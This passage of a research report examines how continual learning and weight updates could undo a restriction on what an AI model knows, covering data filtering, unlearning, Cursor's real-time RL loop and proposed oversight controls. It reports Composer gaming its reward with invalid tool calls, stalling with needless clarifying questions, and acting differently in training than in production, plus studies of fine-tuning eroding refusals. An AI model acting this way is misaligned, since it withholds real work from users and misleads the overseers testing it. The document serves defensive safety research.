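The advantage of document filtering over later safeguards thus ranges from 1.5 times here to more than ten times in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies differ in model size, data and the safeguards they compare, any of which could explain the gap. The advantage may also depend on how widely the subject is spread. Wikipedia sorts biology into its own articles, and weapons-related virology appears mostly in research papers, but health advice appears all over the web, where a document filter will miss many fragments. If this explanation is right, document filtering would be weakest for knowledge of institutions.

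*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies similar masks to mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Training on the hazardous subject can change only certain experts and the router, and the developer can then remove those experts. The method can relocate a subject in a model that has already learned it. In either design, the protection covers only what the model learned before the deletion. Later updates from new text can change any weights that the operator leaves trainable. Shilov and colleagues also expect that their models, like filtered ones, could use the missing knowledge if someone supplied it in context.

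### Results from protein models

Filtering has been less durable in models trained on protein sequences than in models trained on text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compared 3-billion-parameter models on how well they ranked laboratory measurements of viral proteins. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The filtered model scored 0.116 below the unfiltered one, and training it on the withheld data eliminated the gap.

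They also fine-tuned the filtered model on a mixture of viral and non-viral measurements. After 3,000 steps it was still 0.063 behind the unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning, though that gap could be due to chance. Fine-tuning on the task therefore recovered about half of the deficit, while restoring the missing data recovered all of it.

Filtering can also fail to keep knowledge out of a model. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* warns that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of biological foundation models, where common techniques can recover it.

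### What changes when the learner is at work

No published study appears to have tested a filtered model that learns in deployment. In every experiment above, researchers chose the withheld material and trained the model on it in one concentrated run.

The closest work to such a test is *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), which tries to stop a model from learning a subject later. It relies on a property of the units in many networks. A common unit computes h = max(0, a), where a = w·x is a weighted sum of its inputs. The gradient for its weights is

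∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) × x if a > 0, and 0 if a < 0.

A unit learns nothing from a text that switches it off. The method first trains a trial copy of the model on the forbidden subject to see which units become more active. It then trains the real model to push those units well below zero on such text while keeping its other abilities. Updates on other subjects might gradually move the units back, so a test for a working system would have to alternate forbidden and ordinary text over a long period.

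Without direct tests, this report has to rely on the *Deep Ignorance* figures, but a working system might relearn faster than they suggest. Its model would be larger and much more capable than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which scores 45 per cent on MMLU, and Rathi and Radford's trend suggests that larger models recover more easily for their size. The system could also use better training methods. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used plain next-token training on papers, without any study material written by the model itself. In Shenfeld and colleagues' work, self-distillation taught a model far more about recent disasters than next-token training did.

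O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good training data may be the main obstacle for an attacker, since the WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to put together. The materials model would not face this obstacle, because the laboratory gives it purchase orders and permits as part of its job. It could also search for the exact document it needs, whereas the models in the experiments trained on whatever came next in the dataset.

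Other differences between the experiments and deployment favour the restriction. In deployment, relevant text is scattered among unrelated text, and a model that trains on it once may forget it again. A model that regains nine points on multiple-choice questions has also not necessarily learned enough to apply the knowledge, and nobody tested whether the retrained models could carry out a task.

### Withholding knowledge of institutions

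The filter in *Deep Ignorance* worked because the subject it withheld has a distinctive vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term on the filter's list only if at least 40 per cent of its appearances in their labelled biology papers were in papers on that subject. Names of viruses and laboratory strains easily meet this threshold. Institutional words such as "order", "permit", "manager" and "signature" appear in novels, recipes for school kitchens and the acknowledgements of physics papers. A list of such words would flag most of the training data, and a strict filter based on it would also remove history, news and law.

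O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but fails for general tendencies such as toxic language. They tested this on another group's model, trained on text without toxic and harmful material. Fine-tuning it to comply with harmful requests was only slightly harder than doing the same to an unfiltered model, and it was easier to elicit harmful responses from it with examples in the prompt.

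Knowledge of institutions includes both precise facts and general ideas. The laboratory's €5,000 limit is a precise fact that was never in the pretraining data, while the general idea of needing permission comes from every kind of writing. Token filtering could remove many of the sentences that express this idea, but a model might still learn it from what remains, as GPT-2 learned some French from the phrases left in its training data.

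A model filtered to remove text about institutions would therefore probably start with partial knowledge of them, unlike a model filtered to remove virology. It would also be easier to teach, like the student network whose weights already encoded a subject. For this kind of restriction, the model card's figure of 187 million tokens is more likely to overestimate the reading required than to underestimate it.

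## Observation of products whose weights are updated from use

The estimate that a thousand agents could relearn a subject within hours assumed that they all share one set of weights. At least one company has built a similar product. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, has updated its own coding model, Composer, on its users' work and released new versions as often as every five hours. Each round of updates uses billions of tokens, far more than the 187 million in the estimate, but the figures are not directly comparable because Composer learns from how people react to its work rather than by predicting their text.

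### How the update loop works

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

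0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best if it stays silent whenever that chance is below 25 per cent. Training is a form of reinforcement learning and follows the policy gradient,

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)],

where J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward for it, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability the model gave to that action.

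The average E covers only what the current version does. Once the weights change, data from the old version no longer reflect the model's behaviour, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect data for the next step. Frequent release is therefore part of the training method, and a long safety review of each version would delay learning. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and each cycle of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

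Composer does larger jobs. It reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, describe its cycle:

1. Cursor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Software converts these responses into rewards.
3. A training run adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including its own benchmark of programming tasks, to look for significant regressions.
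5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version.

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, but Jackson and colleagues prefer to train on live use because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The method is hard to combine with a restriction on what a model knows about people, since its main attraction is that the model learns from how real people respond. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about systems that learn what their judges approve of, and this method uses approval as the training signal.

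Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on different groups of users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3 per cent. These are Cursor's own figures, and its post doesn't give the number of users or a margin of error. They measure satisfaction and speed, and an edit can stay in the code because nobody checked it.

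### Two habits that nobody chose

Composer also learned two unwanted habits from the updates. One involved tool calls, the commands with which the model opens a file or runs a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success on a task earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds 20 per cent of the time. An attempt with valid calls then has an expected reward of −0.6, while an attempt with an invalid call has no effect on training. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Cursor does not explain in the post how it noticed the problem.

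The second habit was asking needless questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer could not lose reward for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Asking is often sensible, but the reward never penalized asking too much, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

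The loop learns from what released versions do, so both habits must have begun in live use before training could strengthen them. The tests before release evidently did not prevent this, and people had to find the fault and correct the rewards.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, where it raises the score. They say real users notice bad work, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. This argument is reasonable when the person giving feedback is also the person harmed. In the materials laboratory, however, the chemist is pleased to get a toxic chemical sooner, and the safety officer cannot object to an order they never saw.

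Composer also weakens the reassurance that no laboratory can place 25,600 trial orders to train a model on real purchases. A supplier serving 2,560 laboratories that each placed ten orders a day would collect that many in a day. The laboratories' approval limits would differ, so the shared weights would probably not encode any single limit. They could still encode the pattern that small orders arrive sooner, which is the kind of general knowledge about institutions that a restriction should keep out. Purchases give slower feedback than code, which Cursor's users typically judge within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues are already adapting their loop to tasks that last several hours.

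### What the release step protects

Composer's updates are lasting, shared by all its users, made in batches and tested before release. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* defines "continuous training" as automated retraining in which every run has identifiable inputs and produces a version that a team can evaluate before using it. It reserves "online learning" for models that update as each observation arrives. Composer produces separate versions, as in continuous training, but updates almost as frequently as an online learning model.

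Cursor tests the model after every round of training, so it keeps the last-mover advantage that continual learning was supposed to end, but it has to use that advantage four or five times a day. It is unclear from the post whether a person or a script approves each release.

A release test for a domain restriction would also need a different purpose from Cursor's, which checks whether the model has become worse. A model that had become better at understanding how companies approve payments would pass Cursor's test. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 keynote talk, notes that many alignment techniques also assume a single base model that stays the same.

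A model may behave differently in tests than in live use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes detect whether its environment is real or simulated, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. He gives this as a reason to make simulations realistic, but the same concern applies to tests run in them.

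### Which facts entered the weights

Cursor's customers can keep their data out of training by turning on Privacy Mode, according to the company's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. When it is off, Cursor may train on their code, prompts and editing actions. Cursor turns Privacy Mode on by default for team members, and administrators can prevent them from switching it off. Cursor's training data therefore probably includes less work from large organisations than from individual programmers.

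Code contains a lot of institutional knowledge. A purchasing program might state that orders above €5,000 need a second signature, and the comments might explain why. If Composer reads this rule and writes new code that repeats the figure, and the user keeps that code, the update makes the same code more likely when the file containing the rule is in context. It may or may not make the figure more likely in an empty project. Next-token training would be more likely to store the figure itself, because its target is the user's text.

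Cursor's publications do not establish which such facts its updates stored. Outsiders also cannot easily separate the effect of use from that of other training, because *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data for Composer 2.5, a later version, as undisclosed. A customer could put an invented rule in its code with Privacy Mode off, then ask later versions about it in an empty project. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the rule had entered the weights, but a wrong answer would show little, because one line among billions of tokens might leave no trace that a question could detect.

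Composer is also a poor test of whether use can undo a domain restriction, because it never had one. Cursor built versions 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That model already contained a great deal of information about institutions.

Whether a company keeps its promises about training data depends on how it handles the data internally. In the summer of 2026, while SpaceX was buying Cursor, Cursor's engineers were developing a personal AI agent called Grok Bot for SpaceX. According to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*, the engineers found a potential problem in the weeks before the agent's August launch. The investigation does not establish that any data leaked, or that the problem involved Composer's updates. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, found the same training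 clause in Cursor's policy on 9 September, after the purchase.

Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) reports that SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August and merged the two companies' product and model teams. The editor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) describes a rewritten interface and says users can still choose between models, but does not mention how the company trains its own. It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs.

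### Assistants that remember in text

Cursor's editor also has a more familiar kind of memory. *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta* describes a workspace that keeps context over months of work and shares it among many agents. It also mentions a programmer who got much better results by writing project instructions in a .cursorrules file. The user can edit those instructions, but not what Composer's weights have learned from use.

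Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising or correcting a model in an ordinary chat does not change its weights. But the conversation may become training data for a later model. Under Anthropic's *Data policies*, individual users can choose whether the company may train on their chats and coding sessions, and the company does not train on commercial customers' data unless they opt in. Jain observes that most providers release a new model only every few months. For a restricted system, the months between releases would at least give the developer time to filter users' text along with the rest of the training data.

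### Other products that learn from use

Most companies would find Cursor's loop hard to copy, and *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons. The company that trains the model usually cannot access the environment where customers use it, and real work seldom produces a numerical reward. Cursor owns the editor, so it can see whether users keep an edit. The paper proposes extracting lessons from written feedback, such as error messages and descriptions of outcomes, and training them into the weights instead of relying on numerical rewards. If this works outside the laboratory, it would make office work a much more practical source of training data.

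Some companies sell tools for updating a customer's own model. Datawizz (2026) announced a service that turns records of use into training data for specialised language models. In its example of a customer-support agent, staff show which wording they prefer by editing suggested replies, and a reopened ticket counts as a failure. The customer can then train an update and test it on recent traffic before releasing it in stages. This is close to the materials laboratory's nightly fine-tuning, except that the customer decides how often to retrain. A support agent would learn institutional knowledge from its tickets, such as how the company handles refunds, complaints and policy changes. The press release gives no measured results or number of customers. Cursor has also been exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

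Continual learning in factories can involve far less of this knowledge. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a feature from the machine-vision software maker MVTec that adapts to changing production environments. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent relative to the alternatives. The study used real data but did not report on a deployed product. Such systems suggest a simple way to limit what a model can learn from weight updates, which is to give it only sensor readings or pictures of parts, so that it has no emails to learn from. The materials model could not work under that limit because it also has to read orders and permits.

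### What the laboratories have said

Leading AI companies have mostly described continual learning as a research problem they expect to solve. Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was less difficult than it seems. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. That prediction is hard to score because one user might be satisfied with good text memory while another would insist on changed weights. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle to general intelligence.

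A claim that AI is improving itself does not necessarily mean that it learns from use. The Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research and development, under human supervision. Claude is helping researchers build its successor, and its own weights need not change when a customer gives it a purchase order.

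It is less certain whether commercial products use the neural memory designs. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes Hope, the model that Google built to demonstrate Nested Learning, as a prototype. Companies often keep their architectures secret, so a product could contain neural memory layers without any announcement. IBM's Gabe Goodhart gives a commercial reason for caution: "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust." Customers expect a model that worked yesterday to work today, and he warns that one that keeps learning could behave differently for different users.

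## Tests and proposals for keeping a restriction while weights change

An operator who lets a model's weights change has six main ways to stop the changes from undoing a domain restriction. The table rates each one by whether it limits how much the model learns about the missing subject (quantity), whether it limits how well the model connects that subject with other knowledge (integration), and whether people can still see and remove what the model has learned.

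| Control | Quantity | Integration | Visibility | Removability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding updates after each session | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Filtering what the model may learn | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Limiting how far weights may move | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Separate adapters for each customer | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Storing what the model learns as readable text | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
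| Retesting before each release | No | No | Partly | No |

These ratings assume that each control works. Most experiments that test this assumption measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests, rather than whether it still lacks knowledge of a subject.

### How ordinary updates weaken refusals

After pretraining, developers teach a model to refuse some requests, using far less data than in pretraining. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could compromise this safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken it, even when nobody intended that.

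*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws on two later ideas to explain this. One is that fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards its pretraining data, because there is so much more of it than safety data. The other is that the weights at which a model behaves safely form a "basin" with sharp edges, so refusals can hold through many small updates and then collapse suddenly.

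User feedback could also weaken a restriction. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose users object when it refuses a request. Most of them have legitimate reasons, so a model that learns from user satisfaction would gradually learn to refuse less.

Filtering a subject out of the pretraining data may survive such updates better than training a model to refuse. A model that refuses to explain something usually still contains the knowledge. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's internal representation of safety in place but disrupts the later layers that turn it into a refusal. A filtered model has no hidden knowledge of the subject to release, even if fine-tuning pulls it back towards its pretraining data, because that data lacks the subject. This fits the *Deep Ignorance* result that training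 on unrelated text did not restore the withheld biology knowledge.

### Discarding updates after each session

Restoring the released weights after each session prevents knowledge from building up in them across sessions, but it doesn't protect anyone during a session or remove what the model has already written.

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that a brief update on only the user's prompt can make models answer more harmful requests. On average, models answered 4 per cent of harmful requests at least once in ten tries without the update and 17 per cent with it. The two largest models barely changed, so the effect may be smaller in much larger commercial models.

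Antonelli and colleagues also propose a check that could help keep a domain restriction in place. The provider keeps a private set of harmful texts and measures the model's perplexity on it before and after each update. If perplexity falls by more than a set amount, the provider flags the request. The check worked well against their basic attacks, but they doubt it would stop attackers who knew about it.

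An operator could do the same with private texts about institutions. If an update reduced the average loss on them from 3.0 to 2.9 (a fall in perplexity from 20.1 to 18.2), the operator could discard it before the model acted. This test would probably be better at detecting broad learning than at detecting that the model had learned a single approval limit, which would have little effect on the average loss.

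### Filtering what the model may learn

A subject filter reads each document and blocks those about institutions. Bach and colleagues tested a different kind, which ignores the subject and looks at how strongly each example would change the model. For example i, they measure the length of the gradient,

Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)‖,

where xᵢ is the input and yᵢ the desired output. In each batch, the system first drops examples whose loss is unusually high or low. It then keeps a number equal to a fifth of the batch, choosing those whose gradients are closest to the median length. From a batch of 32, about 22 examples pass the first step and 6 remain for training.

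Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four stages and three runs.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
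| Penalty on changes in output (KL) | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Penalty on changes to important weights (EWC) | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Separate directions for each task (O-LoRA) | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Examples with moderate gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Random selection also reduced the harm, so part of the benefit probably comes from training on fewer examples. The remaining gap is large, and the method reduced average task performance little or not at all, but it needed 51 per cent more computation. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points around an average of 18.3 for LLaMA. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected refusals even better, but reduced task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

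Bach and colleagues found that examples with large gradients often had very short answers, which clash with a model's tendency to write at length. This kind of filter could therefore reject a terse table of conductivities and accept a well-written paragraph about approval limits. It might block some text on the missing subject because that text is hard for the model to predict, but it would block unfamiliar chemistry for the same reason.

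Removing the worst examples may not be enough to preserve even refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that datasets without examples that conflict with safety training can damage refusals about as much as datasets that contain them. A subject filter has a similar weakness, because a model can infer an approval limit from hundreds of signatures even if no document states it.

### Limiting how far weights may move

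In Bach and colleagues' tests, general limits on how much training could change a model did little to preserve its refusals, so the direction of an update seems to matter more than its size. The KL penalty barely helped two models and slightly harmed the third. Clipping, which shortens any gradient above a maximum length, reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5 only from 36.7 to 31.2 per cent.

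Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, control direction. Their method protects a model's general abilities while developers add safety training, the reverse of protecting refusals during later work. They first compute gradients on small sets of general examples, which show the directions in which the weights affect those abilities. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span these gradients, the method replaces each safety gradient g with

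g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg).

Suppose the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the gradient for a general ability is (1, 0). The projected gradient is (0, 4), and a step along it leaves the general loss unchanged to a first approximation.

Sun and colleagues tested this with two successive stages of safety training. They measured the average gain over the original model on tests of safety, truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness. Projection raised this gain from 33.98 to 42.74 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.74 to 32.98 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. Although the average rose, Llama's score on one test of refusals fell from 99.9 to 94.5. In a one-stage test, projection lengthened fine-tuning from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

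The guarantee also holds only near the weights at which the protected directions were computed. When Sun and colleagues never refreshed those directions, most of the protection for factual accuracy disappeared. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such failures. An update can start out perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the loss then steers training back into them. Under the paper's assumptions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. Damage of 0.001 after one week would grow to 0.016 after two and 0.256 after four, so a short trial could greatly understate the risk.

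Another approach protects the internal patterns behind refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that attacks on its fine-tuned models succeeded about as often as attacks on the originals, and that the fine-tuned models performed competitively on the new tasks. Updates therefore don't have to destroy refusals, but this approach requires identifying which patterns to preserve.

### Proving that any update is safe

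Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region of weights T in which every point satisfies a chosen requirement:

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

φ is a score for which lower is better, such as the error rate on an earlier task, and δ is the highest acceptable average. In the simplest version, T is a box that gives each weight a lower and upper limit. If a weight's limits are 0.18 and 0.22 and training moves it to 0.25, the operator sets it back to 0.22. The guarantee then holds whatever data or training method produced the update, which would suit a system that learns from documents nobody has selected.

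To check a box, the method computes the lowest and highest output that each part of the network could produce with any weights in the box. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once. The search then enlarges the box as far as the requirement allows.

The calculated ranges become less precise as networks get deeper and wider. The method may have to allow almost no change in the early layers to keep its guarantee. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on a small network for handwritten digits, on the last layer of a larger image network, and on simple classifiers that used the frozen outputs of language models. The method gave useful guarantees of accuracy on earlier tasks, and its actual accuracy was often close to that of ordinary continual-learning methods. They did not certify updates to a whole language model.

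### Whether any of these methods protects ignorance

All the experiments above protect something the model already has, such as a refusal or a skill. In principle, an operator could instead use two of the methods to keep the model from learning something new.

With projection, the operator would compute gradients on private texts about institutions and remove the directions of those gradients from every update. To a first approximation, the model would then get no better at predicting such texts. But the directions must cover the whole subject. When Sun and colleagues protected only a direction based on helpfulness, the model kept much less of its factual accuracy than when they protected one based on truthfulness. Purchasing, inspections and electricity markets might each need several directions.

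With a certified region, φ would be the model's accuracy on questions about the missing subject, and the operator would require it to stay low. The questions are only a sample, so the guarantee needs a margin. For N fresh questions and a 5 per cent risk of error, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' formula gives

margin = √(ln 20 / (2N)).

For the 868 questions in the screened biology test, this is 0.042. To certify accuracy of at most 30 per cent on four-option questions, the worst score anywhere in the region would therefore have to be no higher than 25.8 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The certificate would apply only to questions like those in the sample. It would also cover only knowledge in the weights, so a model could stay inside the region and still read an approval limit in its context.

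The closest experiments concern knowledge that developers removed after training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, removed hazardous biology from a 7-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics or news articles. The biology came back although neither dataset contained any. Their remedy adds a penalty during removal,

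loss = removal loss + λ × (sensitivity to unrelated fine-tuning)²,

where the sensitivity is a gradient measured on an unrelated dataset and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training with one such dataset also helped against others, and average robustness over six tasks improved by 23 per cent relative to RMU, the unlearning method they started from.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also found that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after training on harmless data that does not contain it. By contrast, *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that unlearned models still scored well below the original model on hazardous questions after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. Differences in method and amount of training might explain the conflict. None of this research tests whether a model that never learned a subject can keep working with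 documents about that subject without learning it. Gradient sealing, which blocks learning in units that respond to the forbidden subject, comes closer to that aim but has not been tested for it either.

### Separate adapters and readable text

Giving each customer a separate adapter prevents the pooled learning that could let a thousand agents relearn a subject within hours. An operator can delete the adapter to return to the released model, but this also deletes everything the customer taught it. The adapter also concentrates the local knowledge that matters, because the laboratory's adapter learns from the laboratory's approval rules.

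Separate adapters for each customer greatly increase the amount of testing. A provider with a thousand customers and nightly updates would have to test 250,000 versions in a year of 250 working days. It could update less often, or test only a sample and accept that some customers would use untested versions.

Storing what the model learns as text avoids this problem, since the weights don't change after release and earlier tests of them remain valid. But notes can change what a model does, so the operator has to test the model both with and without its current notes in context. This control fails if the notes become too dense to read, or if nobody recognises that three notes that are harmless individually together explain how to avoid an inspection.

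### Retesting for the missing subject

Before each release, the operator could ask the new version questions about institutions and reject it if the score rises. However, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that conclusions about whether a method had removed knowledge could differ drastically with the type of task. A model might fail multiple-choice questions about approval limits and still split an order correctly when planning a purchase. The tests therefore need several formats, including tasks in which the model acts.

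Small changes are hard to detect. If a model guesses among four options, its score on an 868-question test has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the model gained 0.1 points every night, the test couldn't reliably detect the difference between successive versions, but after 50 nights the model would be 5 points above the released version. The operator should therefore compare each version with both the release and its predecessor. A nightly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would also raise about 18 false alarms a year.

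A relearning test can detect knowledge that asking the model questions does not reveal. The test compares how fast copies of the new version and the released model learn from a small amount of text about institutions.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model which learns from being evaluated may learn to pass evaluations rather than to be safe. To prevent this, the operator should run the tests on a separate copy, discard that copy afterwards, and keep the questions out of every training log.

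The Initiative also hopes researchers will monitor a model's internal structure. If they knew, say, 50 features that produce refusals, they could check after each batch of updates whether all 50 remained. A model's ignorance is harder to monitor this way, because no feature's survival would confirm it. An overseer could instead look for new distinctions. Rathi and Radford's filtered models recognised medical text but had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another. If a restricted model's internal activity began to separate purchasing from inspections more clearly, that would be an early warning.

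*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) compares a model before and after a change and uses the differences to predict side effects. Its biosecurity case study looks for side effects of removing knowledge, so an operator would have to adapt the method to find knowledge that updates had added.

### Rules for systems that keep changing

Besides drift bounds, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that developers keep detailed logs of what a model learned in use, separate the stable parts that hold safety behaviour from the plastic parts that learn, and undergo continuous certification instead of a single approval. A log of training documents would not show what the model retained, and separation is difficult in an ordinary network because the same weights can support both refusals and skills. A frozen model with an adapter comes close to this separation, but the adapter can still change how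 the whole system behaves.

Existing rules often assume that a product stays the same. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Wilf-Townsend (2025) observes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If a model keeps improving in use, such a threshold becomes a poorer guide to its ability, and so does an audit before release. One of Wilf-Townsend's examples, which is close to the materials case, is a university laboratory whose ordinary work slowly adds to a model's dangerous abilities.

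Regulators might monitor models continuously, inspect individual customers' versions, or limit how developers let models change. Monitoring every version would raise privacy problems, since it could expose a laboratory's emails. Liability would also be harder to assign. If a developer withheld knowledge of institutions from a model and a laboratory's paperwork restored it, the laboratory would have caused the change, but the developer would be better able to understand and test for it. Wilf-Townsend doesn't settle who should pay in such cases.

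According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration has published guidelines that allow planned updates to a medical AI model if the maker can show in advance that they are safe. A similar plan for a restricted system could specify which data may change which weights, and which test results would block a release.

A stricter rule would forbid updates altogether. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that fixed systems "are not a viably safer alternative" because a system's own actions alter its surroundings, equipment wears out, people change their goals, and events occur that training did not cover. A frozen system then either gets worse or needs human intervention, and both carry risks. Behdin and colleagues recommend continual checks and a fallback system that operators can switch on if the learner behaves unexpectedly.

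Behdin and colleagues' argument covers systems that receive a reliable reward after release, and it is strongest for skills that decay. For example, a materials model may need new measurements when a supplier changes the purity of an ingredient. Its lack of knowledge about approval limits does not decay like this, so the argument supports updates on chemistry more than updates on office documents. They also accept that periodic retraining can count as continual adaptation, which would allow a test before every release.

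### A testable combination for the materials laboratory

The laboratory could keep its restriction testable by limiting what enters the weights and rebuilding the changed part from a known starting point:

1. The released weights stay frozen, and only the laboratory's own adapter changes.
2. The adapter trains on measurements entered in a form with fixed fields, such as composition, temperature and conductivity. The form has no free-text field in which someone could mention a late delivery or a refused permit.
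3. Orders, permits and emails stay in a searchable text store, and the copy of the model that designs compounds has no access to it.
4. Once a month, the laboratory trains a new adapter from scratch on all the approved measurements. To remove a record, it leaves that record out of the next rebuild.
5. Before using the new adapter, it tests for knowledge of institutions with questions, private texts and a relearning test, and compares the results with the released model's. If the adapter fails, the laboratory goes back to the frozen model.

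Monthly rebuilding should be practical, given Han and colleagues' estimate of the computing time. It also keeps the adapter from drifting over a long chain of updates and requires only twelve tests a year. With this approach, though, the model cannot learn from conversations or from the explanations in laboratory notebooks, which may contain some of the most useful chemistry.

This arrangement tests what the weights contain, but the laboratory still has to buy ingredients, and another copy of the model that read the orders and permits could split an order without any weight change. A person or ordinary purchasing software should therefore add up the total for each chemical and compare it with the permit before placing the orders. That check would stop the three small orders whatever the model had learned.
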